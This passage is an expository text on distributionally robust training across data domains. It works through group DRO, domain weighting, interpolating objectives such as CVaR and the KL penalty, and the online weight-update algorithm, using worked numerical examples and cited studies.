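# Domain weights, average performance and worst-domain performance: distributionally robust training on heterogeneous data

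## Domains, domain weights, and average versus worst-domain performance

Distributionally robust training is a family of machine-learning methods for data that come from several different sources, such as hospitals, languages, regions of the world or kinds of text. Ordinary training minimizes the error averaged over all examples. Large sources supply most of the examples, so a model can have a low average error and still do badly on a small source. Robust training shifts weight towards the sources where the model does worst.

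In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) describe a model that classified land use from satellite images with 55.3% accuracy on images from the Americas and 32.8% on those from Africa. Its worst-region accuracy is therefore 32.8%, regardless of its average accuracy.

### Domains and their weights

A domain is a part of the data with its own probability distribution. Koh and colleagues write $P_d$ for the distribution of domain $d$ over pairs of an input $x$ and a correct answer $y$, and treat the whole dataset as a mixture of these distributions. Researchers choose how to divide the data into domains. In one *WILDS* dataset the domains are five hospitals, and in another they are 8,421 code repositories. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) sort patients by the combination of medical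 tests they received. Researchers who study classifiers often combine the class with another attribute, so that "blond men" and "blond women" are separate domains. Many papers call a domain a "group".

A loss function $\ell$ measures how wrong a model is on one example. The expected loss on domain $d$, for a model with parameters $\theta$, is

$$L_d(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_d}\,[\ell(\theta; x, y)].$$

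Domain weights are non-negative numbers $w_1,\dots,w_m$ that sum to one and set how much each of the $m$ domains counts. The set of all such vectors is the probability simplex, $\Delta_m$. With three domains it is a triangle, and each corner puts all the weight on a single domain. Training with weights $w$ means minimising the weighted sum of domain losses, $\sum_d w_d L_d(\theta)$.

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), has domain weights too, although nobody picks them. Suppose domain $d$ holds $n_d$ of the $n$ training examples, and write $\hat L_d$ for the average loss on those $n_d$. Then

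$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) = \sum_{d=1}^{m} \frac{n_d}{n}\,\hat L_d(\theta),$$

so ERM weights each domain by its share of the data. As Konti and colleagues point out, that share may reflect only how often doctors happened to order a combination of tests while someone was collecting the data. And a small share hides a lot. If a domain has 1.2% of the examples and the model gets 40% of them wrong, the domain adds less than half a percentage point to the overall error. With equal weights over four domains, the same failure adds ten points.

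An average is therefore hard to interpret without its weights, which vary between papers. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, weighted each domain's accuracy equally, so in their income-prediction task a domain of 501 people counted as much as one of 30,301. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested one of their models on a rebalanced test set, then weighted the results by each domain's share of the training data.

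Equal weighting is a special case of importance weighting, which multiplies each example's loss by a fixed number so that training on one distribution approximates training on another. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual weight as the ratio of an example's probability density under the target distribution to its density under the training distribution. With these weights, the expected training loss equals the expected unweighted loss on the target distribution. If the distributions differ only in their domain proportions, the weight is the domain's target share divided by its training share. For example, if a domain has 1% of the training data and a target share of 25%, each of its examples has a weight of 25.

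That ratio is right in the limit of unlimited data. With a finite sample it can rest too much of the model on a few examples. Holstege and colleagues work this out for a linear regression with two domains that differ only in their intercept. The share to give the first domain, so as to minimise expected loss on the target, is approximately

$$p^* = \frac{p_{\text{target}} + \eta\, p_{\text{train}}}{1+\eta}, \qquad \eta = \frac{\sigma^2 (k+1)}{n\,(a_1-a_0)^2\, p_{\text{train}}(1-p_{\text{train}})},$$

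where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $k$ the number of input features, $n$ the number of examples and $a_1-a_0$ the gap between the intercepts. Take a training share of 10%, a target share of 50%, 50 features, and a noise variance and gap of one. With 500 examples the best share is about 29%. With 50,000 it is just under 50%.

### The group DRO objective

Importance weighting needs a target. Often there is none, because nobody knows what mix of domains the model will meet. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the single target with a set of possible test distributions and minimises the worst expected loss over that set. A common set is a "ball" of all distributions within some distance of the training data. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a wide ball contains implausible distributions, and that a model trained against them can be too pessimistic. Group DRO uses a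 smaller and more concrete set, all mixtures of the given domains:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{w \in \Delta_m}\; \sum_{d=1}^{m} w_d\, L_d(\theta).$$

The inner maximum ranges over infinitely many mixtures, but it always equals the loss on the worst single domain. The argument takes two lines:

$$\sum_d w_d L_d(\theta) \;\le\; \sum_d w_d \max_j L_j(\theta) \;=\; \max_j L_j(\theta) \quad \text{for every } w \in \Delta_m,$$

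$$\text{with equality when } w \text{ puts all its weight on a domain with the highest loss.}$$

A mixture is an average, in other words, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. Group DRO thus minimises worst-domain loss.

For a fixed model, the worst case is the corner of the simplex that puts all the weight on the model's worst domain. This does not mean that training should use only that domain, because another domain may become the worst as the model improves. Suppose a model has a single parameter $\theta$, with loss $\theta^2$ on domain A and $4(1-\theta)^2$ on domain B, and A supplies 90% of the data.

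| Training objective | Weights on A and B | Resulting $\theta$ | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Equal weights | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Group DRO | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Equal weights favour the smaller domain too much, and the large domain becomes the worst one. The group DRO solution is the model for which the two losses are equal. Fixed weights of two thirds and one third would give the same model, but finding them requires solving the problem first. Practical algorithms learn the weights during training by shifting weight towards domains with high loss.

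Sagawa and colleagues prove that such weights exist when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the parameters, under some technical conditions. Neural networks do not meet the convexity condition. For the non-convex case, they construct a problem with two data points in which the group DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0. So group DRO can, at least in principle, achieve a lower worst-case loss than any fixed importance weights.

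The objective requires a domain label for each training example, but Sagawa and colleagues assume that the model is not given the domain at test time. When the class is part of the domain's definition, the model could hardly be given the domain, since the class is what it has to predict. The objective also compares raw losses, so a domain can receive more weight just because its data are noisy. Some methods therefore compare excess loss (the loss above the best achievable) instead.

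### Scaling the loss and changing the sampling rate

One can apply domain weights either by drawing examples in their natural proportions and multiplying each loss by a factor, or by leaving the losses unchanged and drawing some domains more often. The two methods are equivalent over the full dataset, where doubling an example's loss has the same effect as including the example twice. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, prove that for any set of sampling rates of the kind they study, there are loss factors that give an identical total loss.

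Large models, however, train by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the direction of improvement (the gradient) from a small random batch at each step. Scaling the losses and changing the sampling both give the right gradient on average, but the scatter around it differs. An, Ying and Zhu (2020) study a rare group that makes up 10% of the sample and should count for 60% in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*. With scaled losses and one example per step, the group appears in one step out of ten on average, and its gradient is multiplied by six. With changed sampling, it appears in six steps out of ten, and its gradient is not scaled. If both groups have gradients of equal size, the mean squared gradient is 3.8 times as large with scaled losses as with changed sampling. The order could reverse if the rare group's gradients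 were much smaller than the common group's. In their toy problem, which has a good minimum and a worse one, a run with scaled losses started beside the good minimum and jumped to the worse one within a few steps, while a run with changed sampling stayed near the good one.

Li and colleagues found the same difference in translation models that learned English to Romanian, with 600,000 sentence pairs, alongside English to Czech or French, with 40 million or more. For the Czech pairing, the variance of the gradient's size between batches was 2.25 with scaled losses and 0.62 with changed sampling. Sampling also converged faster at every setting they tried, but it overfitted sooner. With heavy oversampling, the model began to memorise the Romanian data before it had finished learning French. Both methods reached the same validation loss given enough training steps, so the choice between them affects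 speed and stability more than the final loss. However, few training runs last long enough for the two methods to reach the same loss.

### Which changes in the data group DRO covers

Group DRO suits subpopulation shift, in which the proportions of known domains change but each $P_d$ stays the same. If a model's loss is at most 0.4 on every domain, it is also at most 0.4 on every mixture of them, because a weighted average of the domain losses cannot exceed the largest of them. Group DRO therefore doesn't require a forecast of the future mixture.

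The guarantee no longer holds when the distribution changes inside a domain. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner, or its patients may grow older. In the 2025 paper, Konti and colleagues tested this on census records by predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000. They formed six domains from race and income, made every level of education equally common in the training data, and tested on the natural distribution. Worst-domain accuracy was 8% for ERM, 3% for DRO with a ball around the whole dataset, and 56% for group DRO. Their own method, which adds a ball around each domain, reached 61%. Its gain over group DRO is uncertain, because the standard deviations over ten runs were about four points for group DRO and six for the new method. The 48-point gap between group DRO and ERM is clear, and it suggests that protection against changed proportions can still help when the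 domains themselves also drift.

Performing well on a wholly new domain is a harder problem, known as domain generalisation. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, define the aim as minimising error on a test domain whose distribution differs from that of every training domain and whose data are unavailable during training. In domain adaptation, by contrast, some target data are available. An example of domain generalisation is training a tumour detector on slides from some hospitals and then using it in another. Group DRO gives no guarantee here unless the new domain resembles a mixture of the training domains.

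Real cases often combine these changes. The satellite data in *WILDS* cover the same regions in training and testing, but the test data come from later years. The changes can also be hard to distinguish. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compares 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, includes an image dataset whose smallest domain has no training examples, so domain weights cannot help it.

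### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Three classification datasets recur in this research, largely because Sagawa and colleagues used them. In each, an attribute of the input is correlated with the correct class across most of the training data, so a model can learn to use the attribute as a shortcut for predicting the class. The domains are the combinations of class and attribute, and the shortcut fails on the rare combinations.

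Waterbirds is an artificial dataset. Sagawa and colleagues made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, with 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The task is to tell the two kinds of bird apart. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces, and the task is to determine whether the person is blond. In the training data, 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond, according to the counts in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021). MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the task is to determine whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Contradictions make up 76% of the pairs with such a word and 30% of the others.

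| Dataset | Training examples | Domains | Largest domain | Smallest domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 4 | landbirds on land, 3,498 | waterbirds on land, 56 |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 4 | women who are not blond, 71,629 | blond men, 1,387 |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 6 | entailment without negation, 67,376 | entailment with negation, 1,521 |

The smallest domain has about 1% of the data in Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, but 56 images in Waterbirds and 1,521 sentence pairs in MultiNLI are very different amounts to learn from. Idrissi and colleagues use "subsampling" to mean discarding examples until every domain is as small as the smallest. This leaves 224 of 4,795 images on Waterbirds, 5,548 of 162,770 on CelebA, and 9,126 of 206,175 sentence pairs on MultiNLI. Their alternative keeps all the data and draws from each domain equally often, so on Waterbirds each image of a waterbird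 on land is drawn about 62 times as often as each image of a landbird on land.

### Data mixtures for language models

Designers of large language models face the same choice on a larger scale when they decide how much training text to take from web pages, books, code and many languages. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), defines a data mixture as a vector on the probability simplex whose entries are the sampling probabilities of the domains. These probabilities are domain weights applied by sampling.

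The imbalance can be far greater than in the classification datasets. Li and colleagues cite a multilingual web corpus with 2,733 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and 1 billion of Swahili. A common remedy is temperature sampling, which raises each domain's size to the power $1/\tau$ before converting the sizes to probabilities. At $\tau = 1$ the probabilities match each domain's share of the data, and as $\tau$ grows they become closer to equal. In a mixture of that corpus's English, Italian, Chinese and Swahili, Swahili would get 0.03% of the samples at $\tau = 1$ and about 5% at $\tau = 3.33$, the value used to train the multilingual model mT5.

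Often, though, the aim is to find the mixture that gives the trained model the lowest loss on a held-out evaluation set, as Chen and colleagues formulate it. That set may weight the domains in any way its makers choose. Developers cannot try many mixtures at full size because each trial would require training the model again. Many methods therefore use a much smaller proxy model to search for the weights, on the assumption that the same weights will suit the large model.

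## What it costs to move weight to the worst domain

Moving weight between domains costs something only if the domains need different models. Suppose that one model, $\theta^\circ$, has the lowest possible loss on every domain at once. Then for any domain weights $w$ and any other model $\theta$,

$$\sum_d w_d L_d(\theta^\circ) \le \sum_d w_d L_d(\theta) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_d L_d(\theta^\circ) \le \max_d L_d(\theta),$$

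because each loss on the left is no larger than the matching loss on the right. The same model therefore solves ERM, every reweighted version of ERM, and group DRO.

Such a model exists when the domains agree on the right answers. Two hospitals may see different patients, but if a given scan means the same diagnosis in both, one classifier is best for both, provided that the model class contains it. A large network can also fit domains that have little in common. The ERM models that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence had a training accuracy of at least 99.9% even on the worst domain of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. The average and worst-domain training losses are then both close to zero, and reweighting has almost nothing left to improve. (On new data these models did much worse on the rare domains, but that is a failure of generalisation, not a conflict between domains.)

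More capacity removes the conflict between domains only if the input is enough to determine the right answer. A British reviewer who calls a film "quite good" usually means fainter praise than an American who writes the same words, and a model given only the words has to give both the same score. Limited size also creates conflict, because the parameters a small model uses for one domain are not available for another. Sagawa and colleagues note that trade-offs between losses arise naturally in generative models, which include language models.

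### A two-domain example

In a minimal example of a conflict between domains, a model predicts the same number $t$ for every input. Domain A holds 90% of the data, and its correct answer is 0. Domain B holds the other 10%, and its correct answer is 1. Neither domain has noise, so the squared-error loss is $t^2$ on A and $(1-t)^2$ on B.

If B has weight $w$ in training, the weighted loss is

$$(1-w)\,t^2 + w\,(1-t)^2 = (t-w)^2 + w(1-w),$$

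so the best prediction is $t = w$. The model's answer and the weight on B are the same number. ERM has $w = 0.1$ and predicts 0.1. The average loss, weighted by data shares, is $(t-0.1)^2 + 0.09$, and the worst-domain loss is $(1-t)^2$ as long as $t$ is at most 0.5.

| Weight on B, and prediction $t$ | Average loss (data shares) | Worst-domain loss | Average loss added per unit of worst-domain loss removed, since the row above |
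|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ERM) | 0.09 | 0.81 | – |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 (group DRO) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

Raising the worst domain's weight from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers its loss by 0.32 and raises the average loss by 0.04. Raising the weight further to 0.5 lowers the worst domain's loss by another 0.24 but raises the average loss by 0.12, three times as much as the first step did.

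ERM minimises the average loss, so the average is flat at the ERM solution, and a small step of size $s$ raises it by only $s^2$. The same step lowers the loss on B by about $1.8s$. With a step of 0.01, the average rises by 0.0001 and the worst-domain loss falls by 0.018. Near $t = 0.5$ both curves are steep, and the same step raises the average by 0.008 and lowers the worst-domain loss by 0.010. In any smooth problem, the first small steps can lower the worst-domain loss much more than they raise the average, provided the worst domain's loss still has a slope at the ERM solution. How long this lasts depends on the problem.

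Above $t = 0.5$, domain A is the worst domain, and more weight on B raises both the average and the worst-domain loss. Below $t = 0.1$, both losses are also higher than they need to be. Only the predictions from 0.1 to 0.5 are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other prediction lowers one loss without raising the other.

Equalising the two domains' losses raises the average loss more when B is rarer. If B held 1% of the data, ERM would have an average loss of 0.0099, and equalising would raise it about 25 times, to 0.25. If B held 30%, the average would rise only from 0.21 to 0.25. The size of the increase depends just as much on how the average is weighted. If both domains are weighted equally, the average loss is $(t-0.5)^2 + 0.25$, which is lowest at the group DRO solution, so robustness doesn't worsen the average by that measure. Real networks can usually distinguish their domains to some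 extent, so they need not lose as much average performance. The tuned group DRO models of Sagawa and colleagues lost between 1.4 and 3.5 points of average accuracy.

### Objectives between the average and the worst case

The first shifts of weight toward the worst domain lower average performance the least, which is a reason to stop part of the way. Three common objectives do this. Each starts from reference weights $p_d$, usually the data shares or equal shares, and limits how far the worst-case weights can move from them.

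The simplest is a convex combination of the average and the worst-domain loss:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_d p_d L_d(\theta) + \chi \max_d L_d(\theta), \qquad 0 \le \chi \le 1.$$

Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues (2020), in *Mixed Strategies for Robust Optimization of Unknown Objectives*, use this form for rewards, so their worst case is a minimum. This form gives each domain a weight of at least $(1-\chi)p_d$ and adds the remaining weight, $\chi$, to the worst domain. In the two-domain example, B's total weight is $0.1 + 0.9\chi$ while B is the worst domain, so $\chi = 0.22$ gives $t = 0.3$. The prediction reaches 0.5 at $\chi = 0.44$ and stays there for all larger values, which make up more than half of the range of $\chi$, because any further movement would make A the worst domain.

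Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst part of the data, for example the worst fifth. CVaR over domains treats each domain as a block with a single loss. For a level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, its weights solve

$$\max_{w \in \Delta_m} \sum_d w_d L_d(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w_d \le \frac{p_d}{1-\alpha},$$

a form that Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give for any set of scenarios. The convex combination puts a floor under every weight, whereas CVaR puts a ceiling over it. At $\alpha = 0$ no domain can exceed its reference share. At $\alpha = 2/3$ the ceiling is three times that share, so B's weight can rise to 0.3 and the model predicts 0.3. From $\alpha = 0.8$ onwards the solution is the group DRO one.

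The remaining method doesn't limit the weights but subtracts a penalty that grows as they move away from the reference weights $p$. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_d w_d \log(w_d/p_d)$, which is zero when $w = p$ and positive otherwise.

All three objectives yield the same set of models when there are two domains and one number to predict, but they differ when there are more domains. For example, a fixed model might have losses of 1.0, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 on four domains with equal reference weights. The worst-case weights are then as follows, where $\eta$ is the inverse of the penalty's strength.

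| Objective | Loss 1.0 | Loss 0.9 | Loss 0.3 | Loss 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Convex combination, $\chi = 0.5$ | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| KL penalty, $\eta = 2$ | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Worst case | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The convex combination gives the domain with a loss of 0.9 the same weight as the easiest one. CVaR puts weight on both bad domains but none on the two easy ones, so the model can get worse on them until one of them joins the worst half. The KL penalty gives every domain some weight, and more to those with higher losses. But the weights depend on the scale of the losses, so an $\eta$ that suits one loss function may be far too large for another.

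### The log-sum-exp form of the KL penalty

The KL-penalised objective is

$$F_\eta(\theta) = \max_{w \in \Delta_m} \left\{ \sum_d w_d L_d(\theta) - \frac{1}{\eta} \sum_d w_d \log\frac{w_d}{p_d} \right\}, \qquad \eta > 0.$$

The maximum has a closed form. The penalty's slope becomes infinitely steep as a weight approaches zero, so every weight at the maximum is positive. With a multiplier $\lambda$ for the condition that the weights sum to one, setting the derivative for each $w_d$ to zero gives

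$$L_d - \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{w_d}{p_d} + 1\right) = \lambda \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w_d = \frac{p_d\, e^{\eta L_d}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j p_j\, e^{\eta L_j}.$$

Each domain's weight is thus its reference weight times an exponential of its loss, rescaled so that the total is one. To find the value of the maximum, note that $\log(w_d/p_d) = \eta L_d - \log Z$. The penalty then equals $\sum_d w_d L_d - \frac{1}{\eta}\log Z$. Subtracting it from $\sum_d w_d L_d$ cancels the sums and leaves

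$$F_\eta(\theta) = \frac{1}{\eta} \log \sum_d p_d\, e^{\eta L_d(\theta)}.$$

This is the log-sum-exp form. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) calls it the tilted loss and studies it for individual examples as well as groups.

For small $\eta$, expanding the exponential and the logarithm gives

$$F_\eta(\theta) = \sum_d p_d L_d(\theta) + \frac{\eta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p\big(L_d(\theta)\big) + O(\eta^2),$$

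where $\mathrm{Var}_p$ is the variance of the losses between domains. As $\eta$ goes to zero, only the average remains. A slightly positive $\eta$ adds a charge for unequal losses. This charge does not distinguish a domain that does unusually badly from one that does unusually well, although the neglected terms do.

For large $\eta$, let $M$ be the worst-domain loss and $p_*$ the reference weight of a domain that has it. The sum $Z$ is at least $p_* e^{\eta M}$, from that domain alone, and at most $e^{\eta M}$, so

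$$M - \frac{\log(1/p_*)}{\eta} \;\le\; F_\eta(\theta) \;\le\; M.$$

As $\eta$ grows, the objective approaches the worst-domain loss. With $m$ domains and equal reference weights, the two differ by at most $\log m/\eta$. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same bound with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. For ten domains and $\eta = 10$, the bound is 0.23. If the reference weights are the data shares and the worst domain has 1% of the data, the bound doubles to 0.46, so rare domains need a larger $\eta$ to get the same bound.

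In the two-domain example, the best prediction $t$ satisfies $t/(1-t) = \tfrac{1}{9}e^{\eta(1-2t)}$. It is 0.3 when $\eta$ is 3.4, 0.4 when $\eta$ is 9.0, and 0.45 when $\eta$ is 20, and it doesn't reach 0.5 at any finite $\eta$. If a user increases $\eta$ in equal steps, most of the change in $t$ will therefore come in the early steps.

The reference weights set the other end of the range, and papers choose them differently. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026), which applies the penalty to scans from several medical centres, pulls the weights towards equality. It describes the limit of a very strong penalty as ERM, but equal weights match ERM only if the domains are equally large. In the two-domain example, equal reference weights give $t = 0.5$ at every $\eta$, so no value of $\eta$ gives ERM's prediction of 0.1.

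Researchers usually add the penalty for a practical reason. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) introduces it to stop the weights from collapsing onto a single group. Khan, Cui and colleagues (2026) show such a collapse in *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ for Speech Representation Learning*. They pretrained a speech model to predict four sets of artificial labels for the same audio, and treated each set as a group. Without a penalty, the group with a loss of 3.35 had all the weight at the training step they report, although the other three had losses between 3.29 and 3.31. With a penalty, losses between 3.41 and 3.58 led to weights between 0.23 and 0.28, which match the exponential formula for $\eta = 1$.

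They then fine-tuned each model for speech recognition in five languages. The average word error rate was 8.9% with equal weights and 9.1% with the pure worst-case objective. The best penalty setting, which is between these two extremes, reduced it to 8.4% and beat equal weights in all five languages. However, the differences are a few tenths of a point, and the evidence is indirect because the groups were sets of labels, not domains of data.

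### The frontier between average loss and robustness

All these objectives have a dial that runs from the average to something close to the worst case. Gotoh and colleagues analyse what happens as the dial turns. They consider DRO over an uncertainty set, the set of possible test distributions, whose size $\varepsilon$ can vary. At size zero it contains only the training distribution $P$. For small sizes they show that

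$$\max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}(\varepsilon)} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] + g(\varepsilon)\, S_P(\ell) + \text{smaller terms}.$$

Here $g$ is an increasing function, either $\varepsilon$ or $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for the sets they study. The quantity $S_P$ is the worst-case sensitivity, the rate at which the expected loss rises when the distribution starts to shift in the worst direction the set permits. Minimising the worst case is therefore nearly the same as minimising a weighted sum of expected loss and sensitivity. Varying $\varepsilon$ traces a frontier of solutions nearly Pareto-optimal for those two quantities.

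The second quantity is the sensitivity, not the worst-domain loss, and it depends on the uncertainty set. For the convex combination of average and worst case, the sensitivity is the gap between the worst loss and the average loss. The smaller terms vanish here, so the frontier is exact. In the two-domain example, the gap falls from 0.72 at $t = 0.1$ to 0.36 at $t = 0.3$ and zero at $t = 0.5$. For a small KL ball around the reference weights, the sensitivity is proportional to the standard deviation of the losses.

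CVaR is less intuitive near $\alpha = 0$, where its sensitivity is the gap between the average and the lowest loss. Raising the ceiling on the weights a little takes weight from the easiest domain and shares it among all the others, so at first the objective depends on how easy the easiest domain is. Gotoh and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a shop that must order stock before it knows the demand. Ordinary optimisation gives an order of 24 units, DRO with a set that penalises the standard deviation gives 44, and DRO with capped weights gives 18. The order of 18 shortened the tail of good outcomes and lengthened the tail of bad ones, so by the standard-deviation measure it was less robust than the ordinary solution.

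Robustness can also be expensive in the shop example. At one setting of the standard-deviation version, expected profit fell by 22% (from 13.2 to 10.3), while sensitivity fell by a tenth at most. The remedy was to change the problem by letting the shop pay for the right to return unsold stock. This made the frontier flatter, so robustness cost less.

Better inputs can do the same for a model with several domains. Suppose the model in the two-domain example receives a clue about the domain that is right 90% of the time. ERM then predicts 0.5 when the clue points to B and about 0.01 when it points to A. Its average loss falls from 0.09 to 0.055 and its worst-domain loss from 0.81 to 0.32, with no change in the domain weights. Group DRO with the clue predicts 0.9 or 0.1 and has a loss of 0.09 on both domains. Its average loss therefore equals that of ERM without the clue, while its worst-domain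 loss is a ninth as large. The frontier depends on the model class and its inputs as well as the data, and improving the model class or inputs may help the worst domain more than reweighting does.

### Which models fixed weights can reach

Anyone who knew the right domain weights in advance could train with them fixed and would not need a robust objective. Whether such weights exist depends on the shape of the losses. Each model can be plotted as a point, with its loss on A on one axis and its loss on B on the other. Models with the same weighted loss lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Minimising the weighted loss moves the line as far towards the origin as it can go while still touching an attainable point. When the losses are convex, the edge of the attainable region that faces the origin has no dents, so each Pareto-optimal point minimises the weighted loss for some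 choice of weights. In the two-domain example, setting $w = t$ gives the prediction $t$, for any $t$ between 0 and 1.

For the group DRO solution, the theorem of Sagawa and colleagues requires a loss that is continuous and convex in the parameters, and sets of models and distributions that are convex, closed and bounded. Under these conditions the minimum and the maximum can change places:

$$\min_\theta \max_{w \in \Delta_m} \sum_d w_d L_d(\theta) \;=\; \max_{w \in \Delta_m} \min_\theta \sum_d w_d L_d(\theta).$$

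Let $w^*$ be weights that attain the maximum on the right. The group DRO solution then also minimises the loss weighted by $w^*$. These weights describe the hardest mixture, the one whose lowest achievable loss is highest. In the example, the lowest achievable loss with a weight of $w$ on B is $w(1-w)$. Its maximum is 0.25, at $w = 0.5$, which equals the worst-domain loss of group DRO.

Under the theorem, the robust model minimises the weighted loss, but other models may minimise it too. If the losses were $t$ on A and $1-t$ on B, the right weights would again be equal, but the weighted loss would be 0.5 for every $t$. Training with those weights could end at $t = 0$, where the loss on B is 1. Squared error avoids this problem because its weighted loss has a single minimum.

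A choice between just three models shows how fixed weights can fail without convexity.

| Model | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss with weight $w$ on B | Worst-domain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | $w$ | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | $1-w$ | 1 |
| R | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Group DRO chooses R, but no weighting does, because the smaller of $w$ and $1-w$ is never above 0.5. On the chart, R lies in a dent behind the straight line from P to Q. The two-point counterexample of Sagawa and colleagues has the same structure and the same worst-case losses, but uses a continuous parameter between 0 and 1.

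With equal reference weights, the interpolating objectives select R once their parameters are large enough: $\chi$ above 0.2 for the convex combination, $\alpha$ above 0.17 for CVaR, and $\eta$ above about 0.82 for the log-sum-exp form. Constant weights cannot select R, but these objectives can because their weights depend on the model being evaluated, with the extra weight going to B for P and to A for Q.

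The counterexample proves that fixed weights can fail, but not that they often fail in trained networks. Sagawa and colleagues add that, under some regularity conditions, the group DRO solution is at least a stationary point of some weighted loss, meaning that the gradient of that loss is zero there. Gradient descent with those weights would stay at this point if it started there, but if the point is a maximum or a saddle, a run started elsewhere would be unlikely to converge to it. Common weights, such as the inverse of each domain's size, are heuristics and may not give a robust model.

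When the losses are not convex, choosing a model at random can further lower the worst domain's expected loss. A coin toss between P and Q has an expected loss of 0.5 on each domain, compared with 0.6 for R. Sessa and colleagues tested this idea on a simulated self-driving car behind a slower human driver whose next move was uncertain. The best fixed worst-case plan never overtook in 1,000 runs, while a randomised plan overtook in 408. A randomly chosen classifier offers weaker protection than these results suggest, because whichever of P and Q is chosen still has a loss of 1 on one of the domains.

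## How group DRO learns domain weights during training

Since nobody knows the right weights in advance, Sagawa and colleagues learn the weights and the model together, in small steps. Their algorithm stores a weight $w_d$ for each of the $m$ domains, normally starting from equal weights, and repeats four operations:

1. Draw a domain $d$, with every domain equally likely, and then an example $(x,y)$ from that domain.
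2. Raise the domain's weight exponentially in the loss: $w_d \leftarrow w_d\, e^{\eta_w \ell(\theta;x,y)}$, where $\eta_w$ is the step size for the weights.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Take a gradient step scaled by the weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, w_d \nabla \ell(\theta;x,y)$.

On average, the last operation moves the model in the direction that lowers the weighted loss $\sum_d w_d L_d(\theta)$. The run time is within 5% of that of ordinary training, because computing the loss and its gradient takes nearly all the time. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues use batches that can contain examples from several domains.

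Suppose that a batch contains two domains with equal weights and average losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and that $\eta_w = 0.5$.

| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Loss | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Multiplier | $e^{0.1} = 1.105$ | $e^{0.5} = 1.649$ |
| Product | 0.553 | 0.824 |
| Weight after dividing by the sum, 1.377 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

If the losses never changed, the ratio of the two weights would grow by a factor of $e^{0.4}$, about 1.5, at every step. After ten steps the ratio would be $e^4$, about 55, and domain 2 would have 98% of the weight. With a step size of 0.05, reaching the same weights would take 100 steps.

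The weights after $T$ such steps are proportional to $\exp\!\big(\eta_w \sum_t L_d(\theta_t)\big)$. The KL-penalised objective gives weights of the same form, but with only the current loss in the exponent instead of the sum of all losses so far, which keeps growing. A small step size therefore slows the shift towards the worst domain but does not limit it.

In real training the losses do change, because the model improves on the domains that gain weight. Take the earlier example with a loss of $\theta^2$ on domain A and $4(1-\theta)^2$ on domain B, and suppose the model reaches its best $\theta$ after each update of the weights. With $\eta_w = 0.5$ and equal weights at the start, the weight on A goes from 0.50 to 0.56, 0.60 and 0.63, and is 0.67 after ten updates. At this weight the model reaches the group DRO solution, where the two losses are equal. When the losses are equal, the update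 multiplies both weights by the same number, and dividing by their sum cancels that number, so the weights stop changing. DoReMi, a method for choosing the pretraining data of language models, uses an adapted form of this algorithm.

### A game between a model player and a weight player

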